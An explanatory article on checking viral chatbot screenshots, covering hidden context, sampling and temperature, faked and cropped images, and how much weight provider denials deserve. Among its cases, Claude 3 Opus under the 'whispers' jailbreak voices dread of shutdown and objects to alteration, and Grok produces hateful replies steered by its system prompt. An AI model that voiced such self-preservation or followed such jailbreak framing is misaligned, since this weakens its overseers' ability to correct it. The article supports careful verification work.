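# Replicating Unusual Chatbot Behaviour and Recovering the Context of Viral Outputs

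## What does a chatbot receive before it answers, and how is the answer chosen?

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each run on a large language model, a statistical system trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. People often post screenshots of these programs making threats, confessing to hidden feelings or writing something absurd, and the screenshots spread much more widely than the full conversations. To check such an output, a researcher has to recover the input, much of which the screenshot leaves out, and run it enough times to see how often a similar reply comes back.

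In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted a series of hateful replies that people came to call "Mecha-Hitler". Readers saw somebody's post with Grok's answer underneath, but not the instructions Grok had also received, so they could easily think the post alone had prompted the answer. On 12 July Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, reproduced a statement from the @grok account that he took to be the explanation. According to the statement, the company noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July, ran tests with parts of Grok's instructions removed, and traced the problem to three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third asked for an engaging, human-like reply.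 The instructions also pushed Grok to go along with earlier posts in the same thread, including hate speech.

None of those instructions appeared beside the reply on X, and a screenshot of a single reply would also have cut off the earlier posts. The statement shows how little of the input onlookers could see, but it is a company's account of its own failure and contains no counts, so nobody can use it to work out how much each line contributed.

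### What goes into the context

The context is everything the model receives before it writes a reply, whether or not the user can see it. In a present-day chatbot it can have all of these parts:

| Part of the context | What it is | What a screenshot normally shows |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Instructions that the company or developer running the chatbot places before the conversation | Nothing |
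| Custom instructions | A user's standing preferences, including a chosen personality, which the product adds to each conversation | Nothing |
| Memory | Information from the user's earlier conversations that the product adds to a new one | Nothing, as a rule |
| Earlier turns | Previous messages in the same conversation, from the user and from the model | The last one or two |
| Uploaded files | Documents, images or audio that the user attaches | A file name or thumbnail, if that message is in view |
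| Search results | Text from web pages that the product fetches | A few links at most |
| Tool outputs | Results from other programs that the model can call, such as a calendar or a code runner | A short notice at most |
| The latest message | What the user typed just before the reply | Usually all of it |

The person who took the screenshot may know little more than its viewers about what the chatbot received. Some companies publish their system prompts, but the app does not display them in the conversation, and users can easily forget a personality setting they chose months earlier.

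OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for software developers, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled by origin as developer, user, assistant (the model's own earlier replies) or tool. OpenAI defines the developer's messages as instructions that the model should follow "regardless of messages sent by the user". So if hidden developer instructions conflict with the user's visible message, OpenAI intends the model to follow the hidden instructions. A strange reply to a harmless question can therefore be the result of the model following an instruction that the user didn't write.

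A request to OpenAI that uses web search can include the user's approximate city, region, country and time zone, and a setting for how much of the context to use for search material. Two people who type the same question on the same day may therefore have different web pages in their context and get different answers.

Instructions inside a file can affect a chatbot's answer, as can the file's subject matter. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide to the models the company released in autumn 2026, warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to such instructions, and strongly recommends that developers audit any file the model can reach. The warning concerns coding and office work, where these files often hold standing notes for the model. But anyone who uploads a document for summary without reading all of it can also get an answer affected by instructions they didn't know were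 there.

Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before the reply, and that reasoning can stay in the context for later turns. Users often see little of it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October 2026, omits the text of its reasoning unless the developer asks for a summary. Even a complete transcript of the visible messages can therefore be missing part of the context.

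### How the reply gets written

A language model writes a reply one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a whole common word and sometimes part of a longer one. Given the context, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, then picks a token at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that it is enough to explain why ChatGPT can give several answers to one question. Software adds the new token to the end of the text, the model computes new scores, and the cycle repeats until the reply ends.

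A chatbot usually picks the most likely token, but it can pick another. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* says that when developers request token probabilities, the chosen token may differ from the top candidate at that position.

Temperature adjusts how strongly sampling favours likely text. As Real Python, a site of programming tutorials, describes it, the software divides every logit by the temperature before turning the logits into probabilities:

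p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here p_i is the probability of token i, z_i is its logit, T is the temperature (a positive number) and exp is the exponential function. The sum in the denominator runs over every token j in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose only three continuations are possible, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 at T = 1. Their natural logarithms, −0.105, −2.408 and −4.605, can serve as the logits (adding the same constant to all three would change nothing, since it cancels in the division). At T = 0.5 each logit doubles, which squares the original probabilities and gives weights of 0.81, 0.0081 and 0.0001. Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.8182, gives the new probabilities. At T = 1.5 each logit is divided by 1.5, which raises the original probabilities to the power of two-thirds and gives weights of 0.932, 0.201 and 0.046. These are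 again divided by their sum, 1.179.

| Temperature | Likeliest | Middle | Rarest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 0.00012 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.790 | 0.170 | 0.039 |

The most likely continuation loses only a fifth of its probability between the top row and the bottom one. The rarest goes from about one draw in 8,200 to about one in 25, more than a three-hundredfold increase. Temperature therefore affects unusual replies far more than ordinary ones, and someone who tests a viral output at a lower temperature than the original may never see it. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most likely token each time, though answers from hosted services can still vary.

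A related setting, top-p, can rule out the rare continuation. It restricts the draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen total. In the example, the first two continuations have a combined probability of 0.99, so with top-p at 0.95 the third can never appear.

A rare token at a single position can change the rest of a reply several hundred tokens long, because each token becomes context for everything after it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it minds being switched off, and the three continuations above are the opening words "No", "That" and "Yes". If "Yes" is chosen, the model scores the next token given a reply that already begins with "Yes". Continuations such as "I do mind", which were very unlikely before, are now likely.

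In an invented example, 1% of replies open with "Yes", and a plea to be left running follows in 60% of those and in 0.1% of all others. The overall chance of a plea is then 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about seven in a thousand, and about six of those seven replies open with "Yes". The plea also stays in the context for the next turn. If the user writes back "Why?", the model continues a conversation in which the assistant has already pleaded to be left running, and it may go on to produce a long and apparently consistent confession.

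Some models generate reasoning tokens before the visible reply, and OpenAI counts both towards the limit on what a model generates. If the decisive token is in reasoning that the app doesn't display, the reply can seem to change direction abruptly.

### Exact reproduction and behavioural replication

Sampling limits how often a rerun of the same input can be expected to return exactly the same words. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the context and the tokens already written. If a reply of 100 tokens, about a short paragraph, had a probability of 0.90 for every token, an exact repeat would have a probability of 0.90^100, or about 0.000027. That is roughly one in 38,000 attempts, even though each token was by far the most likely choice. If a few of the tokens were unlikely ones, as viral replies tend to contain, the probability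 would be lower.

Someone who pastes a prompt from a screenshot into a chatbot and gets different words back has learned almost nothing about whether the screenshot is real. A more useful aim is behavioural replication, which means getting the same kind of response again, at a measured rate, under stated conditions. The behaviour rate is the share of attempts under fixed conditions in which the behaviour appears. In the example of the switched-off chatbot, any particular plea might never recur word for word, but pleas of some sort appear about seven times in a thousand attempts. The rate is also more relevant to other users, who will never receive the exact words in the screenshot but may well receive something similar. xAI's tests on Grok also looked for a kind of response, since its staff wanted to know which instructions led to hateful replies in general.

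Measuring the behaviour rate requires a judgement about which replies count as the same kind of behaviour. A definition of "threat" that covers every refusal raises the rate but makes it mean very little, while one that requires the same threat in nearly the same sentence brings the test close to exact reproduction. A researcher does best to write the definition down before reading the new replies, because it is tempting afterwards to count near misses.

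Exact reproduction is still useful when researchers run the model on their own machines. Thinking Machines describe how to make such a system return identical text every time, which helps find software bugs. People who use a company's chatbot don't have this control.

### Chat apps and APIs

Viral outputs usually come from a chat app, such as the ChatGPT website or the Claude mobile app, where the provider assembles the context, picks the model version and sets the temperature. The user controls what they type, the files they attach and a few preferences.

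An application programming interface, or API, is a channel through which a developer's own program sends requests to the model. Anthropic's *Create a Message* describes the basic exchange: the developer sends a structured list of messages, and the model generates the next one. Anthropic calls these conversations "stateless", which means that nothing carries over between requests and the program has to send the whole conversation each time. (In November 2026 Anthropic added a trial feature that keeps a conversation on its servers between requests, with expiry after five idle minutes.)

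Whoever writes the request supplies the instructions, the earlier turns and the tools, and can change one of them while keeping the rest the same, which is a great advantage for replication. The writer also chooses the model. OpenAI lists dated versions such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, so two researchers can test the same one, and according to its reference page, a researcher can get up to 128 replies to the same input from a single request. Old versions are eventually withdrawn, however. OpenAI announced shutdown dates of 17 February 2026 for chatgpt-4o-latest and 23 October 2026 for gpt-4. After a model is shut down, nobody outside the company can try to reproduce a viral output on the model that wrote it.

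A bare API request doesn't include the app's system prompt, memory or search results. A message that drew a threat in the app may therefore get a polite answer through the API, and both results can be valid because the model received different contexts. An API test matches the app only as closely as the researcher can restore the missing context.

The same freedom makes it easy to manufacture an odd reply. A developer can invent earlier assistant messages and send them as though the model had written them. Where a model supports it, OpenAI also lets developers add a bias of up to 100 to any token's logit. In the worked example, a bias of 4.6 on the rarest continuation would raise its probability from 1% to about 50%. A reply obtained through an API therefore needs the full request published with it.

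### Which settings the current APIs still offer

A researcher would most like access to three things: the temperature, the seed and the token probabilities. The seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, so that the same request should give the same reply. Token probabilities would show how likely the striking word was without hundreds of repetitions. APIs report them as natural logarithms, so a value of −4.605 means a probability of 0.01. By late 2026 the large providers had withdrawn much of this access from their newest models.

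OpenAI's reference page from October 2026 still lists a temperature between 0 and 2 and log probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position. It lists the seed as deprecated, meaning due for removal, and OpenAI promises only a best effort at repeatable output. On the newest models, the GPT-6 family, developers have to leave temperature and token probabilities out of their requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none". That setting is available on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. A test with reasoning switched off yields real probabilities, but under different conditions from an app where the model reasons first.

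In July 2026 Google deprecated temperature, top-p and a similar setting, top-k, starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Those two models ignore the values, and later generations are due to return an error. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* confirms that custom values have no effect. A researcher who sets the temperature to zero therefore gets an ordinary reply with no error, and may wrongly report a controlled experiment. Google Cloud still described a seed setting in July 2026, again as a best effort without a guarantee. Its general documentation has also offered log probabilities for up to 20 candidates, but anyone relying on either feature should first check that the particular model accepts it.

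Anthropic's API rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6, according to Real Python. Anthropic's own notes are broadly consistent with this. In October 2026 the company warned that setting temperature, top-p or top-k can produce an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, while a note of 3 November still refers to requests that set them on the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company's notes from 23 September to 9 November do not mention seeds or token probabilities. On models that reject other temperatures, a researcher testing through the API knows the temperature but cannot raise it to make a rare reply appear sooner, and so can estimate how often a behaviour occurs only by repeating the test.

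The newer Claude models also restrict what a rerun can carry over from the original conversation. Reasoning that Claude Sonnet 5.5 produces works only in the account that produced it, or in a linked one. If a second researcher sends the same conversation from another account, Anthropic's system drops the reasoning before the model receives it and returns no error, so the two researchers may wrongly believe that they ran the same context. With Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November, a developer who edits the system prompt or an earlier message and then sends back reasoning from a later turn gets an error. Anyone who wants to test the effect of removing one line of the instructions therefore has to leave out the later reasoning too, so the rerun differs from the original in two ways.

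## Is the screenshot genuine?

Before rerunning anything, a researcher should find out where the words in the screenshot came from, because nobody can measure how often a chatbot gives a certain reply if a person made it up. Someone may have fabricated the image, so that no chatbot ever displayed those words. A person may have written the text and credited it to a model. The model may have written a reply that someone then cropped or edited. Or the model may have written the reply, and the screenshot shows the whole visible conversation.

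| Possibility | How it comes about | Traces it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated image | Someone edits the page in a browser, types into a mock-up or has an image generator draw the window | Links that don't support the answer, a wrong product name or layout |
| Human text credited to a model | Someone types a message and says a bot wrote it, or posts through a bot's account | Mistakes that the real software wouldn't make, an owner with something to sell |
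| Real output, cropped or edited | Someone cuts off earlier messages or changes words before posting | A reply that refers to something out of view, a scroll bar partway down the page |
| Real output, shown whole | The screenshot includes every visible message | Other people get similar answers, and any pages the reply links to exist |

### Fabricated images

Faking a chatbot's reply takes a few seconds and no special software. Desktop browsers include Inspect Element, a tool that lets programmers look at the code behind a web page. It also lets anyone click on a sentence in the page and type over it. The new words appear in the right font, next to the real logo and buttons. The edit changes nothing on the company's servers and disappears when the page reloads, but the forger can take a screenshot first. The screenshot won't have the blurred edges or repeated patches of pixels that examiners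 look for in doctored photographs, because it accurately records what was on the forger's screen.

At least one fake screenshot of a Google AI Overview seems to have reached *The New York Times*. Google began showing these machine-written summaries above the ordinary search results to American users on 14 May 2024, and about a week later people were sharing screenshots of very strange ones. In *AI Overviews*, a blog post from the end of that month, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, acknowledged that some odd answers were real, but wrote that people had also shared "a very large number of faked screenshots".

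The evidence about the newspaper comes from Community Notes, where volunteers on X correct other people's posts and rate each other's corrections. According to a note of 24 May 2024 in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), an X user made one of the images with Inspect Element, and the *Times* issued a correction after using it as an example in an article. In another note from that evening, in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2024), a volunteer also blamed the person who first posted the image and said the answer had never appeared on Google. Neither volunteer described the image or gave any evidence beyond a link to the newspaper's article. The correction is stronger evidence than the notes because newspapers don't like publishing corrections, though the editors may have relied on Google's word.

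Forgers who use this method tend to give themselves away by forgetting to change other parts of the page. An AI Overview links to the pages it draws on, so if someone replaces the answer but not the links, the linked pages will have nothing to do with the new answer. The same check can support a real screenshot. One overview recommended eating at least one small rock a day. VERIFY, an American fact-checking team, reported in *AI-generated search results aren’t always accurate* that the linked page belonged to ResFrac, a company that works on hydraulic fracturing. In 2021 ResFrac had reprinted an article from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, partly because the photograph showed one of ResFrac's advisers. Once the screenshots spread, ResFrac added a message to the page welcoming its "AI visitors". Neither Google nor the people posting screenshots controlled that page, so it is useful independent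 evidence. This check isn't available for the many chatbot replies that have no links.

Layout can also help, since a screenshot may show a button that the product didn't have at the time or a model name that the company never used. But companies often test different designs on different users, so an unfamiliar layout is little more than a reason to look harder.

Some forgers don't start from a real page. Some websites arrange any typed text as a chat, with the logo and coloured bubbles, but their designs tend to go out of date when the real product changes. An image generator draws the whole window, including the letters, as one picture, so it can make mistakes that a browser wouldn't, such as two slightly different versions of the same letter, uneven spacing between lines or an icon that doesn't exist in the app. As generators improve, the absence of such mistakes becomes weaker evidence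 that a screenshot is genuine. Some generators attach a record of origin to the image file, but a screenshot of the image is a new file without that record.

A screen recording that begins with a page reload and scrolls through the whole conversation is harder to fake than a still image, but a browser extension can edit the page again after every reload. A share link is better evidence because it shows the provider's copy of the conversation, which edits made in the browser don't change.

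### Human text credited to a model

On 18 June 2024, an account on X that was arguing with another user posted what looked like an error message from its own software. The message included an instruction in Russian to argue for the Trump administration on Twitter in English. It also appeared to show that the account had run out of credits for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Readers took the account for a Russian propaganda bot that had exposed itself by accident. In its October 2024 case study *Hoax*, OpenAI concluded that someone had apparently written the message by hand.

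OpenAI gave two reasons that anyone with the screenshot could check. The message contained what looked like JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, but it wasn't valid. For example, JSON requires double quotation marks around both the label and the text, so `{"model": "gpt-4o"}` is valid and `{model: 'gpt-4o'}` isn't. Free online checkers will reject the second version. The message also contained the wrong name for OpenAI's model.

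These defects are good evidence that OpenAI's servers didn't send the message in that form. They don't prove that a person typed it, because a careless programmer could have written a bot that garbles error messages and uses a nickname for the model. OpenAI's account records add some evidence that a person typed it. The company found that somebody, probably in the United States, had used its models to write earlier posts for the same X account. Those posts were meant to start arguments about fantasy gaming, motorcycles and whether the world is flat. In most cases the user had mainly told the model to be argumentative, with no consistent political aim, which doesn't fit well with the Russian instruction in the supposed error message. Outsiders can't inspect these records.

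OpenAI also stated that its models didn't generate the message. This is weak evidence against the screenshot, because billing software produces notices about expired credits, so the models wouldn't have generated a real notice either. The faulty JSON, the wrong name and the instructions in the account are much better reasons for doubt.

One screenshot of the original post shows only five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes, while OpenAI estimated that posts about it spread at least a thousand times further. Most readers therefore saw a copy, without the account's other arguments that might have made them suspicious.

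In January 2026 a user on X claimed that Anthropic had banned them from Claude, and the message that spread with the claim also mentioned a report to the authorities. Anthropic denied banning legitimate accounts, and BleepingComputer reported in the headline of its story, *Anthropic*, that the message wasn't real. Repeated prompting can't help here because a ban notice is standard text that a company's software displays, so there is no prompt to rerun and no behaviour rate to estimate. A researcher can instead compare the wording with notices that other banned users have received, but must also check where those notices came from, since people usually publish them as screenshots too.

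The general story was believable. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that it also shares intelligence about malicious operations with authorities "where appropriate". Some bans are mistakes. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* covers a complaint by Pato Molina, technology chief of the Argentine finance company Belo, that Anthropic had shut down more than 60 of his firm's accounts. Anthropic cited policy violations without specifying which terms, and the accounts were restored after the suspension proved to be a false positive. But none of this makes the viral notice more likely to be authentic, because a forger who wants people to believe a notice will choose something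 that could happen.

### Moltbook and the problem of who wrote a post

With Moltbook, the difficulty was mostly in telling who had written the posts. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched the site in late January 2026 as a discussion forum for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks for their owners. Humans were only supposed to watch. Within days, people were sharing screenshots in which agents appeared to want encrypted channels that humans couldn't read.

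*In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an unnamed researcher investigated the three most viral of these screenshots. The researcher traced two to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that didn't exist.

The missing post suggests that the image was fabricated. The other two screenshots are harder to classify. Someone who sells a messaging app for bots has an obvious reason to want bots to ask for private messaging, but a link to such a person doesn't establish who wrote the words. The owner may have typed them, told an agent what to write about, or left the agent to choose. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the Associated Press that the site probably held a mixture of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics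 that humans had chosen with prompts (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*). A post of the last kind is a model's output, but it isn't evidence that the model came up with the idea.

Finding the post on Moltbook couldn't settle the matter either. Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz found that he could obtain credentials that let him pose as any agent on the site, and that he could edit any existing post. Until he helped the site fix these flaws, a reader could have seen the screenshot's exact words there and still not known whether an agent had written them. Nagli also told Huamani that there was no way to verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one.

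The number of accounts did not show how many independent agents were taking part. The site listed more than 1.6 million registered agents, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the database, and Nagli had told his own agent to register a million accounts. A researcher who finds the same alarming idea in fifty posts would need to know how many people were behind them before counting them as fifty independent observations.

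The style of a post is also weak evidence of who wrote it. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that models have learned from both Reddit posts and science fiction about AI, so an agent told to post on Moltbook will write a Reddit comment full of AI clichés. A person pretending to be an agent would write the same thing. People did pretend, apparently quite often. According to an *MIT Technology Review* article quoted in *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026), people posing as bots had posted many of the viral comments, though the quoted passage includes no count.

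Web archives such as the Wayback Machine keep dated copies of public pages, but they don't normally hold private chatbot conversations. If an archive has a copy of a public post from before the screenshot spread, then the post existed, and the researcher can compare its wording with the screenshot. If there is no copy, the post may still have existed, because archives save only part of the web and an owner can delete a post before any archive saves it.

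An archive may preserve the argument about an image but not the image itself. Birdwatch Archive's record of the Community Note about the faked Google answer contains the note's text, its timestamps and dozens of ratings. It includes only a link to the post on X, with a warning that embedding posts from the site no longer works reliably. Anyone who comes across a suspicious post should therefore save the address, the time and a full copy of the page straight away.

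### Real replies that someone has cropped or edited

Cropping is the easiest way to mislead people with a real output. A user can ask a chatbot to answer with only the sentence "I am afraid of what they will do to me", then crop the request out of the screenshot. The model did produce the sentence, and the provider would find it in its records. Sometimes the crop leaves a clue, such as a scroll bar halfway down the page or a reply that begins by agreeing to a request that isn't shown, but a close enough crop may leave none.

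Small edits are even harder to notice. One post from the account behind the "Russian troll" message contained an ableist insult about the intelligence of the person it was arguing with. OpenAI found that its models hadn't written the insult and concluded that someone or something had apparently added it before the comment was posted. The rest of an edited comment can still be the model's work, so a reader who checks its style or asks the same model for a similar comment may well conclude that the whole text is authentic. Catching the added word requires comparing the post with the saved original, which only OpenAI and the account's owner could do in this case.

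Researchers who find that most of a screenshot is right should still consider that one sentence may have been altered. Such a screenshot will pass nearly every test of layout, links and style, and the altered sentence may be the reason it went viral.

### How much is a provider's denial worth?

The provider usually knows more than anyone else. It may hold the original conversation, it knows which instructions the model had received, and it can search any records it has kept for a particular sentence. It also has a reason to hope that an embarrassing output is fake. In *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search*, Willison wrote that he had heard of providers talking internally about "screenshot attacks", meaning bugs whose main danger is that someone will take an embarrassing screenshot. This is hearsay, but plausible.

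A provider's confirmation deserves more trust than its denial, because the company gains nothing by admitting to a bad answer it never gave. Google confirmed to VERIFY that several notorious overviews were real search results, including advice to eat rocks, a suggestion to put glue in pizza sauce, a false report of extra payments to veterans and a claim that Barack Obama was a Muslim president. VERIFY's own staff had seen the answer about veterans after searching for "va stimulus check", so the evidence for that one doesn't depend on Google.

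These admissions make Google's denials somewhat more credible, since the company evidently wasn't rejecting everything. But the denials were rather vague. Reid named three topics on which people had faked dangerous answers (depression, leaving dogs in cars, and smoking while pregnant) and wrote that those overviews "never appeared". She didn't list the images or explain how the company had checked. Somebody with a screenshot about another subject couldn't tell from her post whether Google considered it fake.

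Even journalists who read the post had trouble applying it. Quartz reported as fact that AI Overviews had suggested that a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge, and a few lines later quoted Reid's denial that the answers about depression had ever appeared. Her denial seems to cover that screenshot, but the article doesn't connect the two.

It isn't clear how common the fakes were. Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* describes many of the most viral screenshots as fake, whereas the Associated Press's *Google makes fixes to AI-generated search summaries after outlandish answers went viral* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that a few of the fakes had spread widely. Neither article includes a count, and Google didn't publish one.

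A low rate of policy violations across all users is a poor reason to dismiss a particular screenshot. Google reported finding content that broke its policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries for which an AI Overview appeared. Outsiders can't check this figure, but even if it is right, a billion such queries could produce up to about 140 violations, any of which could become a viral screenshot.

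OpenAI's finding about the error message is much more convincing than Google's general denial. OpenAI discussed one identifiable post and pointed to defects that outsiders could see, the bad JSON and the wrong name, so part of its evidence doesn't depend on its private records. It also admitted that the same account had been using its models to bait strangers, which was unflattering to the company.

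Anthropic writes its own ban notices, so it is in a strong position to know whether this one was real. It is also easier to support a denial of one particular message than a denial that the company ever bans legitimate accounts. Anthropic can check the message against the notices it sends, but a single mistaken suspension, such as the one at Belo, disproves the broader denial.

A false denial is risky for the company, too. The user may still have the conversation in their account and could open it in front of a journalist or publish a share link. This gives the company a reason to check before it answers, at least if the user is identifiable and hasn't deleted the chat. If the screenshot came from an anonymous account that has since disappeared, the company is unlikely to be contradicted, so its denial deserves less weight.

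Sometimes no provider has records that could settle the question. On Moltbook, the company behind a model might have been able to confirm that its model had generated a post, but only if it could match the post to a customer. Moltbook itself held the posts, but in a database that Nagli had been able to alter.

### Why failing to reproduce an output doesn't prove forgery

In her blog post, Reid encouraged anyone who came across one of the faked screenshots to run the search themselves. But in the same post she announced more than a dozen changes meant to stop the odd answers from appearing, including better detection of nonsensical queries such as "How many rocks should I eat?", which had produced one of the real screenshots. Someone who followed her advice the next day could have searched for the rocks answer, found nothing, and wrongly concluded that the screenshot was fake.

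Platformer's reporter saw for himself that Google was recommending eating one to three rocks a day, but the recommendation had gone by the time he published his article. Google removed the Obama answer immediately because it broke the company's content policies. The more harmful or embarrassing a genuine answer is, the sooner the provider is likely to remove it, so people often can no longer reproduce the screenshots they most want to check.

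Answers also change because of sampling, even when nobody has tried to fix them. The Associated Press asked Google which wild mushrooms are safe to eat, and got a different answer when it asked again about a week later. Mary Catherine Aime, a mycologist at Purdue University, found problems in both answers, including advice in the first that could lead people to deadly lookalikes of edible puffballs. Google had changed its system in between, so the comparison can't separate the effect of those changes from ordinary randomness. Someone who searched only the second time wouldn't have seen the first answer, even though it was genuine.

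A few failed attempts to reproduce a rare behaviour are weak evidence that a screenshot is forged. Suppose a researcher initially thinks the screenshot is as likely to be genuine as forged, and that the behaviour would appear in one reply out of 200 if it is genuine and never if it is forged. The researcher runs the prompt 20 times under the original conditions and sees nothing unusual. The probability of this result is 0.995^20, or about 0.90, if the screenshot is genuine, and 1 if it is forged. The chance that the screenshot is genuine therefore falls only from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 1), or about 47%.

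If the person who posted the screenshot claimed that the chatbot "always" says this, or says it half the time, 20 failed attempts would count heavily against that claim, as long as the provider hasn't changed the model and the researcher has restored the whole context. A reply that appears half the time would be absent from all 20 attempts only about once in a million such tests. Even if the claim is false, the screenshot may be genuine, and its owner may only have exaggerated how often the reply appears.

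Companies don't always distinguish between failing to reproduce an output and having evidence that a screenshot was forged. The Google spokesperson who replied to VERIFY grouped together examples "that were doctored or that we couldn't reproduce". Showing that somebody doctored an image requires positive evidence, such as an unaltered copy, an admission or a detail the real software couldn't have produced. An image that Google couldn't reproduce may accurately show an answer that one user received once.

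## How can missing context change what an output means?

Once a researcher is satisfied that a model wrote the words in a screenshot, they need to find out what it was replying to. For example, the reply might be "I do not want to be deleted". If the user typed "Repeat after me" followed by that sentence, the reply shows only that the model can copy text. If the user asked for a story about a robot on its last day, the sentence is a character's dialogue.

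A leading prompt invites or presupposes the striking answer, such as "You must dread being deleted, don't you?" A reply that agrees is weak evidence that the model would bring up the subject without such a prompt. Such an answer might also come after hours of talk about machine consciousness, in which the assistant has already described its fears many times. Or the user might have asked about a web page that contains the same words, and the model may be quoting it.

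Finally, the user may have asked for a pasta recipe, with nothing in the context about deletion. People who see only the sentence in a screenshot probably imagine a case like this, which would be the most interesting one. It would be evidence of what the model tends to write, but we would need a further argument to show that the model wants anything.

| Explanation | Context that would confirm it | Context that would exclude it |
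|---|---|---|
| The user dictated the sentence | A request to repeat it, or to answer with only those words | All the user's messages, if none asks for it |
| The user asked for a story or a role | A request for fiction or a character, perhaps many turns earlier | The whole conversation, if it has no such request |
| The user asked a leading question | A message that treats deletion as something the model fears | The user's messages, if none suggests an answer |
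| Hours of conversation led up to it | Earlier replies in which the assistant already has hopes and fears | Proof that the conversation began with the message in the screenshot, with no memory added |
| A web page or file supplied it | The sentence, or something close to it, in the search results or an upload | The text of every page and file the model received |
| A hidden instruction set a personality | A character description in the system prompt, custom instructions or memory | The full text of all three |
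| The user asked about something unrelated | The complete context, with nothing in it about deletion or frightened machines | Any of the confirming evidence above |

A single message can be enough to show that the user dictated a chatbot's sentence, but showing that nothing prompted it requires the complete context. A reply can also have several explanations at once. For example, a user can ask the chatbot to play a role, continue the role-play for two hours and then ask a leading question.

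A user may ask a leading question without realising it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares some research on AI deception with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded his sessions with a chimpanzee called Nim, and later saw in the videos that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. Decades earlier, a horse called Clever Hans had seemed to do arithmetic by stamping its hoof, but it was taking its cue to stop from its trainer's breathing. A chatbot user who sincerely wants to know whether the model is suffering can give the same kind of cue in writing.

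Some invented figures show how much the prompt matters. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model tends to object to deletion in all sorts of conversations, then sees it produce a sentence objecting to deletion. If the user dictated the sentence, the model would repeat it 99% of the time with or without this tendency, so the reader's estimate should stay at 10%. If a leading question gets the sentence 60% of the time from a model with the tendency and 40% of the time from a model without it, the estimate should rise to 0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.40), or about 14%. If a question about pasta gets the sentence 1% of the time with the tendency and 0.01% of the time without it, the estimate should rise to about 92%.

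That last figure applies to somebody who asks about pasta once and gets the sentence, but not to a viral screenshot, which people picked out from millions of conversations because it is odd.

### Claude 3 Opus and the "whispers" prompt

In March 2024, just after Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, Mikhail Samin published conversations in which the model claimed to be conscious and afraid of deletion. He also published his opening prompt and settings, which people who post alarming outputs seldom do. He had used the API with no system prompt, usually at a temperature of zero. Readers could therefore see what he had asked and know that no app had given the model a hidden personality.

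Samin opened with the stage direction "whispers" and told the model that nobody would see the exchange if it whispered. He then asked for a story about its situation that didn't name any companies, "as someone might start to watch over your shoulder". The context therefore already contained a secret, a possible eavesdropper and a request for fiction before the model wrote anything.

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, used the same opening on 6 March and continued the conversation into the next day. He published all 43,000 words in *A Conversation on Consciousness with Anthropic's Claude* (Shanahan, 2024), keeping his typing errors in case they had affected the replies. He labelled the first message a jailbreak, meaning a prompt designed to get around a model's trained restrictions.

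Claude's first reply was a story about an AI called Charlie, which lives under constant monitoring and hides its true self. At the end, Claude stopped whispering and described the story as "just a bit of creative storytelling". Shanahan then whispered a fairly open question about Claude's consciousness. Claude said it was uncertain, but also wrote of dreaming of going beyond its limitations.

Shanahan's third message was a leading question that assumed Claude was conscious: "If you were shut down, that would extinguish your consciousness, wouldn't it?" Claude called the idea "frightening, to be honest". Shanahan later remarked that Claude usually denied being conscious when they weren't whispering, and asked why. Claude gave fear of its creators as one reason. He then told Claude that it could safely open up to him, and its next reply mentioned "a kind of existential dread" about being altered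 or terminated.

A screenshot of those words alone would leave out the conversation that led to them. They came in the seventh reply, after six exchanges in which Shanahan and the model had together built up a character with secrets and a sympathetic listener. Shanahan didn't take the confession at face value, either. In his next message he asked whether the "I" in that sentence referred to the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or something else.

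People who commented on Samin's post tried the prompt themselves, with mixed results:

- One commenter got much the same whispering character in Anthropic's chat app. It objected to alteration without its consent, whereas the ordinary Claude accepted retraining unless this would make it less helpful, harmless or honest.
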